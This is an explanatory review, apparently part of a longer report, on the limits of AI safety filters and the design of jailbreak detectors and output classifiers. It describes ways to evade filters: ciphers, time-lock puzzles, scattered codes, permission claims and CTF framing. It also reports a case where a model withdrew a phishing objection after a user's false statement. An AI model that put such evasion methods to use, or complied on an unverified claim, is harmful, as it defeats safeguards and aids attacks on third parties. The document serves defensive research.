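Kim and colleagues show how much depends on the quality of the definition. DecodingTrust, a safety benchmark, counts an answer as toxic if Perspective API, an automated tool, scores it above 0.5. The benchmark's toxicity figures for five models ranged from 32% to 92%. When the researchers used the same tool to filter the answers, all five figures fell to zero, and the models did just as well as before on SQuAD, a set of harmless reading-comprehension questions. This result is circular because the same program filtered and scored the answers.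 The researchers argue that such benchmarks measure only how well a defence enforces the benchmark's own definition, which nobody has checked.

A filter based on another definition did much worse. HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, includes a classifier that judges whether an attack succeeded. When Kim and colleagues used it as a filter, it rejected 64.3% of a model's answers to the SQuAD questions, and the model's score on them fell from 51.7% to 16.8%. Both filters enforced their definitions exactly, but the second would be useless in a product. Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers should put more of their effort into better definitions.

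### Why no filter can be complete

Better definitions can only help so much, and computer scientists have tried to state that limit precisely. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives the most general result. It considers a guard, a program that blocks or passes each output of a model that can produce any finite string. A guard that never blocks a permitted output or passes a forbidden one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it.

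A list of banned phrases passes this test, so an exact guard exists for "purple". A policy fails the test if it depends on what a program does when someone runs it. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can always determine whether an arbitrary program has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. For a policy like this, any guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

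Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already applied Rice's theorem to filters that look for malicious code. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes programs of unlimited length running on unlimited memory. If answers have a maximum length, the set of forbidden answers is finite. Amer and colleagues point out that an exact guard must then exist, even if only as an enormous list. Building that list would be impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, and somebody would have to decide which of them to forbid.

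Glukhov and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem that covers answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, such as a cipher, and that the user may be able to reverse it when the filter cannot. It also assumes that if a text is forbidden, so is any disguised version that the user can turn back into it.

If a policy permits some outputs and forbids others, we can pair a group of permitted outputs with an equal number of forbidden ones. Some reversible transformation turns each forbidden output into its permitted partner, so any permitted output might be a transformed version of a forbidden one. A filter that checks only the output cannot rule this out, so by the third assumption it must block the permitted output too. A consistent policy must therefore permit either every output or none.

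The proof is sound, but it requires a filter to block any text that someone might have a key to decode. If a remark about the weather stands for a page of instructions, the key to decode it must contain most of that page, so anyone who has the key hardly needs the chatbot. An ordinary cipher avoids this problem because its key is short, but its output usually looks scrambled, and a developer can choose to block text that the filter cannot read. Fluent text with a hidden message would be harder to catch, but producing it takes much more skill from the model.

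Glukhov and colleagues also describe limits to their results. The models of 2023 often made mistakes when transforming text, and an attacker usually doesn't know in advance which outputs the filter permits. More importantly for current systems, the second theorem does not apply to filters that check the prompt and answer together (exchange classifiers) or that read the model's internal activations (probes). The argument from Rice's theorem still applies to exchange classifiers. Since no filter will be complete, the researchers recommend treating this as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users.

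### Hiding harm behind a long calculation

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reached a similar conclusion from cryptography, without assuming that the user and the model share a secret. They rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. The standard version uses the function

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q

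Here p and q are prime numbers, r is a random number below n, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n and r has to square r and take the remainder, then do the same to each result, for t squarings in total. As far as anyone knows, extra processors don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The person who made the puzzle knows p and q and can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

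For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77 and the slow route takes ten squarings. The shortcut divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60 and uses the remainder, 4, as the exponent. This gives 2⁴, or 16, the same answer as the ten squarings. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long and a very large t.

Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside a prompt that looks ordinary. A large model can run long enough to solve the puzzle, but a filter that must run much faster cannot. They prove that for some models, no filter of this kind can distinguish the harmful prompts from innocent ones.

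Their theorem about outputs is stronger in one way, because it covers filters that run for longer than the model. For any model M, they construct a model M′ and a measure of harm under which M′ gives harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from M's ordinary ones. The theorem depends on the squaring puzzle being as slow to solve as it seems, which decades of experience support but nobody has proved. It also depends on a model built to hide a puzzle in the random choices that determine its wording, though in a hosted chatbot the company's own software makes those choices. The harm appears only after a calculation far too long for the filter, and neither the filter nor the model can look up the result.

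That last condition makes the theorem less relevant to most jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if harmful outputs are easy to recognize. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. But a beginner who wants to make a poison needs instructions that a beginner can follow, and a classifier can usually follow them too. The difference in time is real, however. A user can leave a laptop running overnight to unlock an answer, while a filter on a live chatbot may have a fraction of a second to check the answer.

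The version presented at a conference the following year, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), added experiments. The researchers sent 1,097 jailbreak prompts through two small open filters, Llama Guard 2 (8 billion weights) and ShieldGemma (2 billion). Each filter checked the prompts first, then the answers that three models gave to the prompts it let through. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts and 59% to 67% of the resulting answers, so 20% to 23% of the jailbreaks got past both checks. With ShieldGemma, 66% to 71% did. When they encoded the prompts, Llama Guard let through 66% to 88% of them.

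The filters did poorly, but these results have little to do with the theorem, since most of the prompts contained no puzzle. The results may also make output checking look worse than it is. The output check received only exchanges that the same filter had already missed once, and an answer counted as a bypass even if it contained nothing harmful.

### What the theorems leave open

A company running a chatbot can accept a filter that sometimes fails, as long as it makes harmful answers slow, unreliable and risky to obtain. The theorems don't set a minimum on how often a filter must fail in practice.

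Amer and colleagues prove that, in ordinary use, a guard can have a very low average error even when a perfect filter is impossible. However many strings are possible, some finite set of them accounts for, say, 99.9% of what a model writes. A guard could pass the permitted strings in that set and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden output through, and it would wrongly block fewer than one output in a thousand. Nobody knows a general method for building such a guard, and for some policies no single method can exist.

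Averages say little about attackers, who choose their prompts to find the errors. For this case Amer and colleagues give a simple bound:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the least damage such an output does. With one attacker in 10,000 uses and a σ of 0.5, the bound is 0.00005λ. A filter that cuts σ to 0.01 makes it fifty times smaller. None of the theorems prevents this, and σ is something that testers can estimate. When testers need hours instead of minutes to find a jailbreak, as the UK's AI Security Institute now does, the developer also has more chances to notice an attack.

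Refusal training has limits too, so the theorems are not a reason to rely on it instead. Amer and colleagues also show that a model that states only true sentences of arithmetic must omit infinitely many true ones, so a perfectly trained model would have to withhold harmless answers, just as a perfect filter would. Glukhov and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that if a trained model has any chance of misbehaving, some prompt will make it misbehave. Ball and colleagues report that a later attack inspired by their puzzles got past the safety training of several companies' chatbots.

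### Must the guard be as capable as the model?

Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. Wei and colleagues had called in 2023 for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model. They expected weaker safeguards to fall further behind as models learn subtler ways to hide a message, and thought even expert human reviewers might struggle with disguised text unless they had help.

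Checking an answer can be easier than training a model never to give it, as shown by the Purple Problem, which forbids a model to output the word "purple". One line of code enforced this rule perfectly, but training could not make models with 7 billion weights always follow it. Harmful answers are much harder to define, but recognising one still takes less ability than writing one. A classifier can learn to recognise that a text gives quantities and temperatures for making a nerve agent without being able to work out the synthesis.

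Current systems also work without running a full-sized guard model on every exchange. OpenAI's slower reasoning model, for example, judges only what a fast classifier passes to it. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 reliably stopped the technique that Amazon had reported, though a known technique is easier to stop than a new one.

Wei and colleagues' argument is stronger on what a guard must be able to read. A guard has to understand any language, code or cipher in which the model can give a useful answer, or else block what it cannot understand, including for people who have good reasons to use it. A probe offers a way to meet this requirement with little extra compute, because if the model has decoded a cipher in order to answer, the activations that the probe reads may contain signs of the decoded meaning. This fits the one part of Ball and colleagues' conclusion that concerns a filter's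 access rather than its size, their argument that a filter without access to the model's internals will not be enough. A company guarding its own model already has that access.

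## Can a jailbreak be recognised by the answer format it demands?

A detector can recognise some jailbreaks by the answer format they demand, mainly the ones that people copy from each other. It does much worse on new ones, because an attacker can usually change the format and still get the harmful answer. It also flags many harmless requests, since people often specify a format for ordinary reasons. Developers have good reason to block a request for its format mainly when that format would make the answer unreadable to a classifier.

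### What a detector can look for

A prompt might ask how to purify a restricted chemical and tell the model to format the answer as a form with certain headings. A detector could react to the formatting instruction, the form in the answer, or the purification procedure itself.

| Signal | Evidence | When it is available | How an attacker can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format instruction | Wording of the prompt | Before the model writes anything | Reword it, ask for another format or leave it out |
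| Response template | Opening words, headings and layout of the answer | From the first few tokens | Ask for a different layout |
| Harmful content | Meaning of the answer | Once the answer says something useful | Have the model disguise it in a way the attacker can undo |

Checking the prompt for a format instruction is the quickest option, and blocking the prompt saves the compute needed to generate an answer. But the instruction only shows what the user asked for, and the model might have refused anyway. If the requested template appears in the response, the model has started to comply with the instruction, but the answer may still be harmless. The models that Qi and colleagues retrained could start a harmful answer and then stop and refuse, and a model can also fill in the template with nonsense.

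An attacker can usually change the format easily. A format instruction helps a jailbreak by making a refusal less likely, and many different formats can do that. The harmful content is harder to change because it is what the attacker wants. An attacker can ask for it in disguise, but handling the disguise tends to make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using two jailbreak methods that break up the question and disguise the answer. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

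### Why format is a tempting signal

Jailbreaks circulate on sites such as Reddit, often as templates with a gap where each user inserts a question. The rest of the template, including any format instruction, stays the same, so a developer who has seen one copy can recognise the others. This technique is called signature matching, and antivirus programs have long used it to find known viruses.

The simplest signature is a string rule that searches each prompt for a distinctive sentence. An engineer can write one in minutes, and it needs almost no computing power. If it blocks the wrong prompt, the reason is easy to find. But an attacker can get past it by changing a single word in the sentence.

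A similarity match tolerates small changes. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, compares the set of distinct words in a new prompt, A, with the set in a known template, B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The top line is the number of words that appear in both texts, and the bottom line is the number that appear in either. If each text has 100 distinct words and they share 90, the similarity is 90/110, or 0.82. A rule that flags anything above 0.8 would therefore still catch such a template after someone replaced ten of its words. Another method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

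Classifiers can learn surface cues without anyone listing them. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) describes an earlier classifier that outperformed general moderation systems by using cues such as role-play framing, which was strongly associated with jailbreaks.

Similar checks exist for answers. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares its detector with two simple judges. One searches the answer for phrases typical of a refusal, and the other for phrases typical of compliance. These searches take little compute, but a model may well use the same phrases when it agrees to help with a cake recipe as when it agrees to help with a poison.

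Phrase matching can be unreliable even for the easier job of spotting refusals. In *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, Kim, Na and Choi (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite jailbreak templates and searched its output for refusals using the words "sorry", "apologize" and "unable". Some of the original templates already contained one of these words, and the search could also miss refusals worded differently, so people checked the borderline cases.

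### Templates that change with each request

In that study, Kim, Na and Choi mainly set out to build a more varied set of test prompts. In a fixed template, only the question in the gap changes. They also made what they call embedded templates, in which the harmful topic appears in several places and the surrounding text changes to suit it. They combined 20 templates of each kind with the same 22 harmful questions, giving 440 prompts of each kind.

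They then computed an embedding for every prompt and measured how widely each template's prompts were spread. On two measures of variance, prompts from embedded templates were between five and six times as spread out as those from fixed templates. A similarity filter that matched only close neighbours of a known prompt would probably catch most copies of a fixed template but miss many versions of an embedded one.

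Matching on shared words might work better. The embedded prompts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.88 to the templates they came from. Two texts with that score and 100 distinct words each would share about 94 of them. So a developer who has the original template might still recognise the rewritten versions, even though their embeddings are more varied.

Neither conclusion is certain, because Kim, Na and Choi didn't test any detectors. They also took the fixed and embedded templates from different sources, so some of the difference in spread may come from the templates they started with.

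Signature matching has a more basic problem when a language model writes a completely new template, because the developer has no original to compare it with. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates detectors that read a model's internal activations, points out that many jailbreaks change the wording and structure of the prompt while keeping the harmful intent.

A signature rule could score perfectly against attack templates chosen in advance, yet fail after a few attempts by an attacker who watches the detector's scores and tries again. The main test in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* uses templates chosen in advance, and the paper treats the attacker who adapts as a separate problem.

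### Ordinary requests dictate formats too

Software developers often need an answer in an exact format because another program has to read it. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) studied 2,163 harmless prompt templates, the fixed text that an application wraps around each user's input, from open-source applications, including some from Uber and Microsoft. They found that 39.7% of the templates specified an output format or style. Apart from ordinary text, the most common format was JSON, which sets out data as named fields. Nearly two-thirds of the templates that asked for JSON also listed the field names.

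Many of developers' formatting instructions would look suspicious to a detector that searched for attempts to suppress a refusal. An application may fail if the model adds a friendly sentence before the JSON, so developers tell the model to write only JSON. Mao and colleagues tested such an instruction on 15 prompts. It raised the share of answers containing only JSON from 40% to 100% for Llama 3 70B, and from 87% to 100% for GPT-4o. Such an instruction also rules out an apology, although the developer was probably only trying to stop a program from crashing.

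The 39.7% is a share of templates. The share of traffic may differ, because one application may send its template a million times a day while another has no users. The figure also depends on labels assigned by a language model, and people who checked a sample found 86% of the labelled components correct. Even so, a rule against format instructions would be usable only if the true share were tiny.

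People who type directly into a chatbot also specify formats. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, takes its instructions from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Format specifications are one of its four main categories, and its examples include a request for CSV, a plain-text format for spreadsheets.

### What happens in a million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, and 10% of them specify an answer format. Ten of the million are jailbreaks that would get a harmful answer, and five of those ten specify a format. A content classifier catches 80% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, whether or not the request specifies a format.

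These numbers are invented, except for 0.05%, which is the flag rate Cunningham and colleagues measured on Anthropic's traffic. The example uses it as the false positive rate, which assumes that every flag was a mistake.

| What the system flags | Harmless exchanges flagged | Jailbreaks caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any format instruction | 99,995 | 5 |
| Harmful content | 500 | 8 |
| Only exchanges with both | 50 | 4 |

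The format rule flags almost 100,000 harmless requests to catch five jailbreaks, or about 20,000 per jailbreak. A company could not block that many users or have reviewers read that many conversations.

Requiring a judgement of harmful content as well cuts the number of harmless exchanges flagged to 50, a tenth as many as the content classifier flags by itself. But the combined rule catches only half as many jailbreaks as the content classifier, because it ignores every harmful answer that came without a format instruction. If attackers stop dictating formats and their jailbreaks still work, the combined rule catches none of them, while the content classifier still catches eight.

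The example also shows that format is weak evidence of a jailbreak. A format instruction appears in 50% of the jailbreaks and 10% of the harmless requests, so finding one multiplies the odds of a jailbreak by about five. The content classifier flags 80% of the jailbreaks and 0.05% of the harmless exchanges, so a flag multiplies the odds by about 1,600.

Matching the signature of one particular jailbreak can be much stronger evidence of an attack than matching a general rule about formats. Suppose a long, distinctive template appears in two of the ten jailbreaks and in two harmless requests, perhaps from journalists asking how it works. Half of the matches would be attacks. The signature would miss the other eight jailbreaks, but it would flag very few harmless requests.

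### What real attackers typed

Many attackers don't seem to need a special format. In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of prompts and other files left behind by people using AI for cybercrime. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had accidentally exposed these files online, including prompts to coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

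Talos found that the user usually just claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Some users said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack, and others described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws. Some attackers split a project into harmless-looking pieces or described it in neutral language. A rule that looked for unusual format instructions would miss all of these approaches.

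In one case, a man running a bulk email operation asked an AI model whether his plan was legal. The model objected that he was sending "account update" messages to people who might have no account, and called the plan close to phishing. It withdrew the objection after one false statement in plain English, his claim that the addresses belonged to former users of his website. His own files described the addresses as coming from other companies' customers.

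The logs contain format instructions, but these are little help in identifying the criminals because legitimate users may also want well-organised output. One operator, who was harvesting passwords and access keys, told the AI to sort the results for each service into three files. Another user, apparently a legitimate bug-bounty researcher, told it to save every finding with its evidence and prepare a report for submission.

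Talos doesn't give counts, so "most of the time" can't be turned into a percentage. Its sample consists of cybercriminals careless enough to expose their files, and more careful attackers may use other methods. Attackers may also need more than a claim of permission in areas with stronger safeguards. The testers who attacked Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, for example, used riddles, substitute words and questions split into parts.

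Unlike a format check, a content check can detect that the model has written a tool for breaking into computers. But it doesn't fully settle these cases, because a thief and an authorised security tester may want exactly the same code.

### Instructions that make the answer unreadable

A format instruction is much more suspicious if it would make the answer unreadable to the output classifier. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code, or that would make the answer impossible to understand without the prompt. Their output classifier can't interpret a code that only the prompt defines, but the input classifier receives the definition and can block the request before the model writes anything.

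The classifier judges how the instruction would affect the answer, rather than applying a general rule about formats. A request for JSON can pass because an output classifier can read JSON. A well-known text encoding is not necessarily a problem either. Cunningham and colleagues note that a classifier can interpret many disguises without access to the prompt. The difficult cases are private substitutions defined only in the prompt.

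Such a rule will still catch some harmless requests. A teacher might want a puzzle in a secret code, and a company might replace its clients' names with made-up labels before asking for a summary. To limit these mistakes, Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier on harmless requests.

Attackers can try to hide the code by scattering it through a long prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that this sometimes got past the input classifier, but that the attack often became easier to detect once the model began to answer. The model had to reassemble the pieces, and the result often resembled the ciphers that the classifier had learned to block. Their exchange classifier, which is the input classifier reused without special training, can detect this.

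A detector can also look for answers that don't resemble ordinary language. It can calculate the answer's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text:

perplexity = 2^( −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ P(wᵢ) )

N is the number of words and P(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave word i. If every word had a probability of 1 in 8, the perplexity would be 8. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random characters.

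In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Against Moderation Guardrails via Cipher Characters*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested two defences against a jailbreak that disguises a model's answers. Without either defence, the jailbreak succeeded between 52% and 84% of the time across four models. Blocking answers with a perplexity above 500 reduced its success rate to zero, and so did having a second model remove the disguise and judge the text underneath.

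These are good results against a single known attack, but the researchers didn't test an attacker who adapted to the checks or report how many harmless answers each check would block. A perplexity limit might well block a harmless list of serial numbers or a DNA sequence, and it would miss a harmful answer disguised as a fluent riddle. Perplexity checks on prompts have a similar weakness. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes them as limited to attacks that add unreadable strings of characters. Removing the disguise before judging the content should cause fewer false alarms, because a harmless message would still be harmless after decoding.

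### Where format evidence is useful

A signature is best used as a quick repair. When a jailbreak template starts to spread, a developer can block exact copies within the hour, then spend longer retraining a classifier to recognise the harmful answers the template produces. The signature will soon go out of date, but by then it may have stopped many people who copied the template and wouldn't know how to modify it.

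A looser match is better used to send an exchange for closer inspection than to block it, but it still has to be reasonably specific. In the example of a million requests, sending every request with a format instruction to a second classifier would mean checking 10% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' first two-stage system also sent about 10% of traffic to its second classifier, but they had set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks from their internal testing. The format rule would need about as much second-stage computing but find only half of the jailbreaks.

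Format evidence can also help investigators after an attack. A shared template can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated, and traces of a prompt sometimes survive in the model's output. Securitricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026) describes attackers who presented their requests as security competitions or searches for software flaws. The model repeated this framing in the attack code, including in passwords, cloud session names and the labels the code sent to the computers it contacted. The owners of the targeted systems could therefore search their own records for these traces without seeing the prompt.

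## How does a modern output classifier work?

A modern output classifier is a language model that a developer has retrained to score text for harm. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how to build one. Its Constitutional Classifiers from January 2025 scored prompts and answers separately. Their successor from January 2026 scores them together and also uses the activations of the model it guards.

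### From general judges to trained ones

The simplest output check is to ask a language model whether an answer is harmful. Phute and colleagues proposed this in 2023, putting the finished answer into a new prompt for the model to judge. The judge can be the same model that wrote the answer. The method needs no training, and the judge never receives the jailbreak prompt. But the user has to wait for the whole answer and then for the verdict.

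Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is a language model specialised in judging whether text is harmful. Meta made it by further training a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on prompts and answers labelled by type of harm. Given a conversation and a list of forbidden categories, Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" and names any category the text falls under.

Anthropic's researchers also started with untrained judges. Sharma and colleagues later compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet acting as a judge. They gave the judge instructions alone, instructions to reason first, or 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers were built from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they stopped more jailbreaks, turned away fewer ordinary users and cost less to run. Adding examples to the judge's prompt helped but made it longer.

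The researchers had also tried adversarial training on the guarded model, but in preliminary experiments, teaching it to refuse attacks that had worked did not reliably generalise, for example from ordinary text to code. This is the mismatch Wei and colleagues had described, and it was one reason the researchers turned to classifiers.

### Writing the rules and generating the examples

Developers build a Constitutional Classifier by first writing a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising any Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also covers ways to evade the controls on buying such chemicals.

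The permitted list is longer. It includes baking and batteries, but also insider trading and fake identity cards, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical-weapons content. Other entries, such as the purification of natural gas and release systems for a computer program, share words with the forbidden topics. These presumably make the classifier less likely to flag text just because it contains "purification" or "release".

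The permitted topics protect legitimate users and also help to catch attacks. In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed the examples based on these topics and kept only a general pool of harmless text. Robustness was more than 40% better with the examples than without them. A classifier that gives high scores to harmless chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking students, which lets more harmful answers through.

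The researchers then use a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to be useful but not to refuse. It writes prompts on every topic, with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals, because the classifier might learn to block refusals if they stayed in the collection as examples of harmful answers.

Because a model writes the examples, the developer can change the definition of harm by editing the list and generating new examples. In preliminary experiments, the team found topics that an earlier classifier had wrongly blocked, added them to the permitted list and retrained, which reduced false positives. Kim and colleagues had urged researchers to work on better definitions of harm, and most of this definition is in plain English, which makes it easy to inspect.

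The team then augmented the examples, making altered copies that kept their meaning. They translated and paraphrased the examples, changed the background instructions, applied known jailbreak techniques, and combined several of these changes. For the prototype, they augmented both harmful and harmless examples, so the same unusual format could appear with either label and the classifier had to learn from the content. Classifiers trained with more kinds of alteration generally caught more attacks.

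The prototype's training data also included new attacks that a language model devised from descriptions of known ones. The researchers left this material out when training the later chemical-weapons classifiers because some of its supposedly harmless examples were so close to the forbidden topics that they made the labels unreliable.

An output classifier has an advantage when a prompt uses a technique that is missing from the training data. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on jailbreaks with unfamiliar alterations, and the output classifiers did better on these than on jailbreaks with familiar ones. The researchers suggest two reasons. A strange prompt can still produce an ordinary-looking harmful answer, so an attack that is new to the input classifier may not be new to the output classifier. Many of the unfamiliar jailbreaks also made the guarded model write worse answers,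 which may have looked more suspicious.

For the chemical-weapons classifiers, the team started from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had only been pretrained. Starting from a finished chatbot gave worse results, probably because its safety training had already taught it a different definition of harm. For instance, it might treat all discussions of explosives as forbidden, when the constitution forbids only those connected with chemical weapons.

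### Scoring an unfinished answer

Sharma and colleagues gave their output classifier a value head, a small layer that turns the classifier's activations at each token into a single number, z, which the function σ converts into a probability. Their input classifier instead receives the prompt inside written instructions that end with an unfinished verdict, and the next word it predicts completes the verdict. Predicting the verdict this way was also somewhat more accurate for answers, but the researchers chose the value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler to build.

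The training loss for the output classifier is

loss = λ × L + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

The label y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, equals −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so it is large when pₜ is close to the wrong label. L is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which the researchers keep to limit how much training changes the model, and λ sets the weight of L.

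Sharma and colleagues preferred to set pₜ to the running maximum (the highest score so far) rather than the current score, σ(zₜ). The running maximum matches what happens in use, because once the system has stopped an answer, a lower score on the next token can't restart it.

If an answer has three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5, the system would stop at the second token. The table gives the sum of the BCE terms under each choice of pₜ.

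| Label of the complete answer | Current score | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.53 | 2.51 |
| Harmful | 4.27 | 3.02 |

The running maximum increases the penalty for the false alarm if the answer is harmless, because the 0.7 counts again at the third token. If the answer is harmful, it removes the penalty for the later drop to 0.2, since one high score would have been enough to stop the answer.

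The running maximum has a disadvantage in training. Only the highest-scoring token tells the classifier how to change, which can make training unstable. The researchers therefore blended the two choices:

pₜ = (1 − ω) × σ(zₜ) + ω × max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ))

ω starts at 0, so every token contributes. It rises steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, after which only the running maximum counts.

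An output classifier may correctly flag an answer only after the user has received harmful information. To measure how often this happens, the team took 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts. They cut off each answer the classifier had blocked at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold, leaving the text the user would already have received. A language model then checked these shortened answers and found harmful information in 117 of them, so the system stopped too late in 1.17% of all attempts.

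The software also has to act on the flag. The fault in Anthropic's test let through 128 extra tokens, roughly a hundred English words, which is enough for several steps of a procedure. Cunningham and colleagues report that such infrastructure bugs can be effective jailbreaks and recommend testing the complete system as well as the classifier.

### Judging the answer together with its prompt

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, because attackers could make an answer's meaning depend on the prompt.

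A modern output classifier checks the prompt before the guarded model writes anything, then scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation.

Reprocessing the prompt for every batch would take a lot of computation. In a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, Sharma and colleagues found that the input averaged about 19,300 tokens and the answer about 600. The exchange classifier avoids most of the repeated work by storing and reusing its computations on the prompt.

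An exchange classifier takes in text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can influence it more directly than through an answer alone. In Anthropic's tests, the benefit of the extra context outweighed this risk, and the rate at which attackers found serious vulnerabilities fell by about half. The researchers could have kept an output classifier as a further check, but they chose the simpler design. It still needed about 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to process every answer.

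### Escalating instead of refusing

To reduce the compute this requires, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the smaller model checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger model, which decides whether to block them.

The first stage can raise many false alarms because a flagged question only goes to a second check. A chemistry student whose question is flagged, for example, will usually still get an answer. The researchers could therefore set the threshold low enough to send about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

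The main risk in a cascade is that the first stage misses a harmful exchange, because the second stage then never receives it. If the first stage escalates 99% of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 95% of those, the system blocks about 94%. Improving the second stage could raise that to at most 99%.

The first stage also uses most of the compute. The smaller model was about a third of the size of the larger one. If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, 100 exchanges take about 33 units at the first stage and 10 at the second, or 43 instead of 100. The first stage's share is 77%, the same as Cunningham and colleagues report for the real system. Making the first stage more efficient would therefore save more compute than doing the same for the second.

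### Reading the guarded model's activations

A probe makes a much cheaper first check. At each token t, the linear probe that Cunningham and colleagues trained computes

pₜ = σ(zₜ), where zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

Here ψₜ is the list of the guarded model's activations at that token, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant, b. Training sets w and b but leaves the guarded model unchanged.

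For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

The probe worked best with activations from every layer, and got worse as the researchers used fewer layers. It needed only about a quarter of their training data, and adding more made no difference. The researchers put most of their work into the loss function, because a single score from a linear probe can be noisy and the labels apply only to complete exchanges.

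To deal with the noise, the researchers average the score over a window of M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M (with m = M)

The window length M is 16 tokens, and both longer and shorter windows gave worse results. Suppose one token in a harmless answer gets a z of 12 and the other 15 get −2. That one token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.99%, but the average z is (12 − 30)/16, or about −1.1, which gives a probability of about 25%. Harmful instructions usually continue for longer than one token, so they can raise the average and keep it high.

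In live use, the system instead keeps an exponential moving average. It adjusts this average slightly with each new score, so it only has to store one number rather than the last 16 scores.

### Two answers with the same opening

Labels are difficult because a harmful answer can begin harmlessly. For example, two answers might open with the same paragraph on the history of industrial chemistry, after which answer A gives instructions for making a weapon and answer B discusses factory safety. In the training data, every token in A is labeled 1 and every token in B is labeled 0, including those in the shared opening.

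With ordinary cross-entropy, the probe minimises its loss on the opening by predicting a 50% chance of harm, because a lower estimate increases the loss on A and a higher one increases it on B. But the opening is harmless, so a probe in live use should give it a low score.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving each position a weight that depends on the probe's own score there:

loss = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

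The weights wₜ, which are separate from the probe's weights w, add up to 1. The setting τ controls how much extra weight high-scoring positions get. When τ is very large, all positions count almost equally, and when it is very small, only the highest-scoring positions matter. The researchers used a τ of 1.

To simplify, suppose each answer has only two scored positions, the opening and the rest. If the probe gives the opening an average score of −4 and the rest of A an average score of 4, the second position gets about 3,000 times the weight of the first. The mismatch between the harmless opening and A's harmful label therefore contributes almost nothing to the total loss, which is about 0.02.

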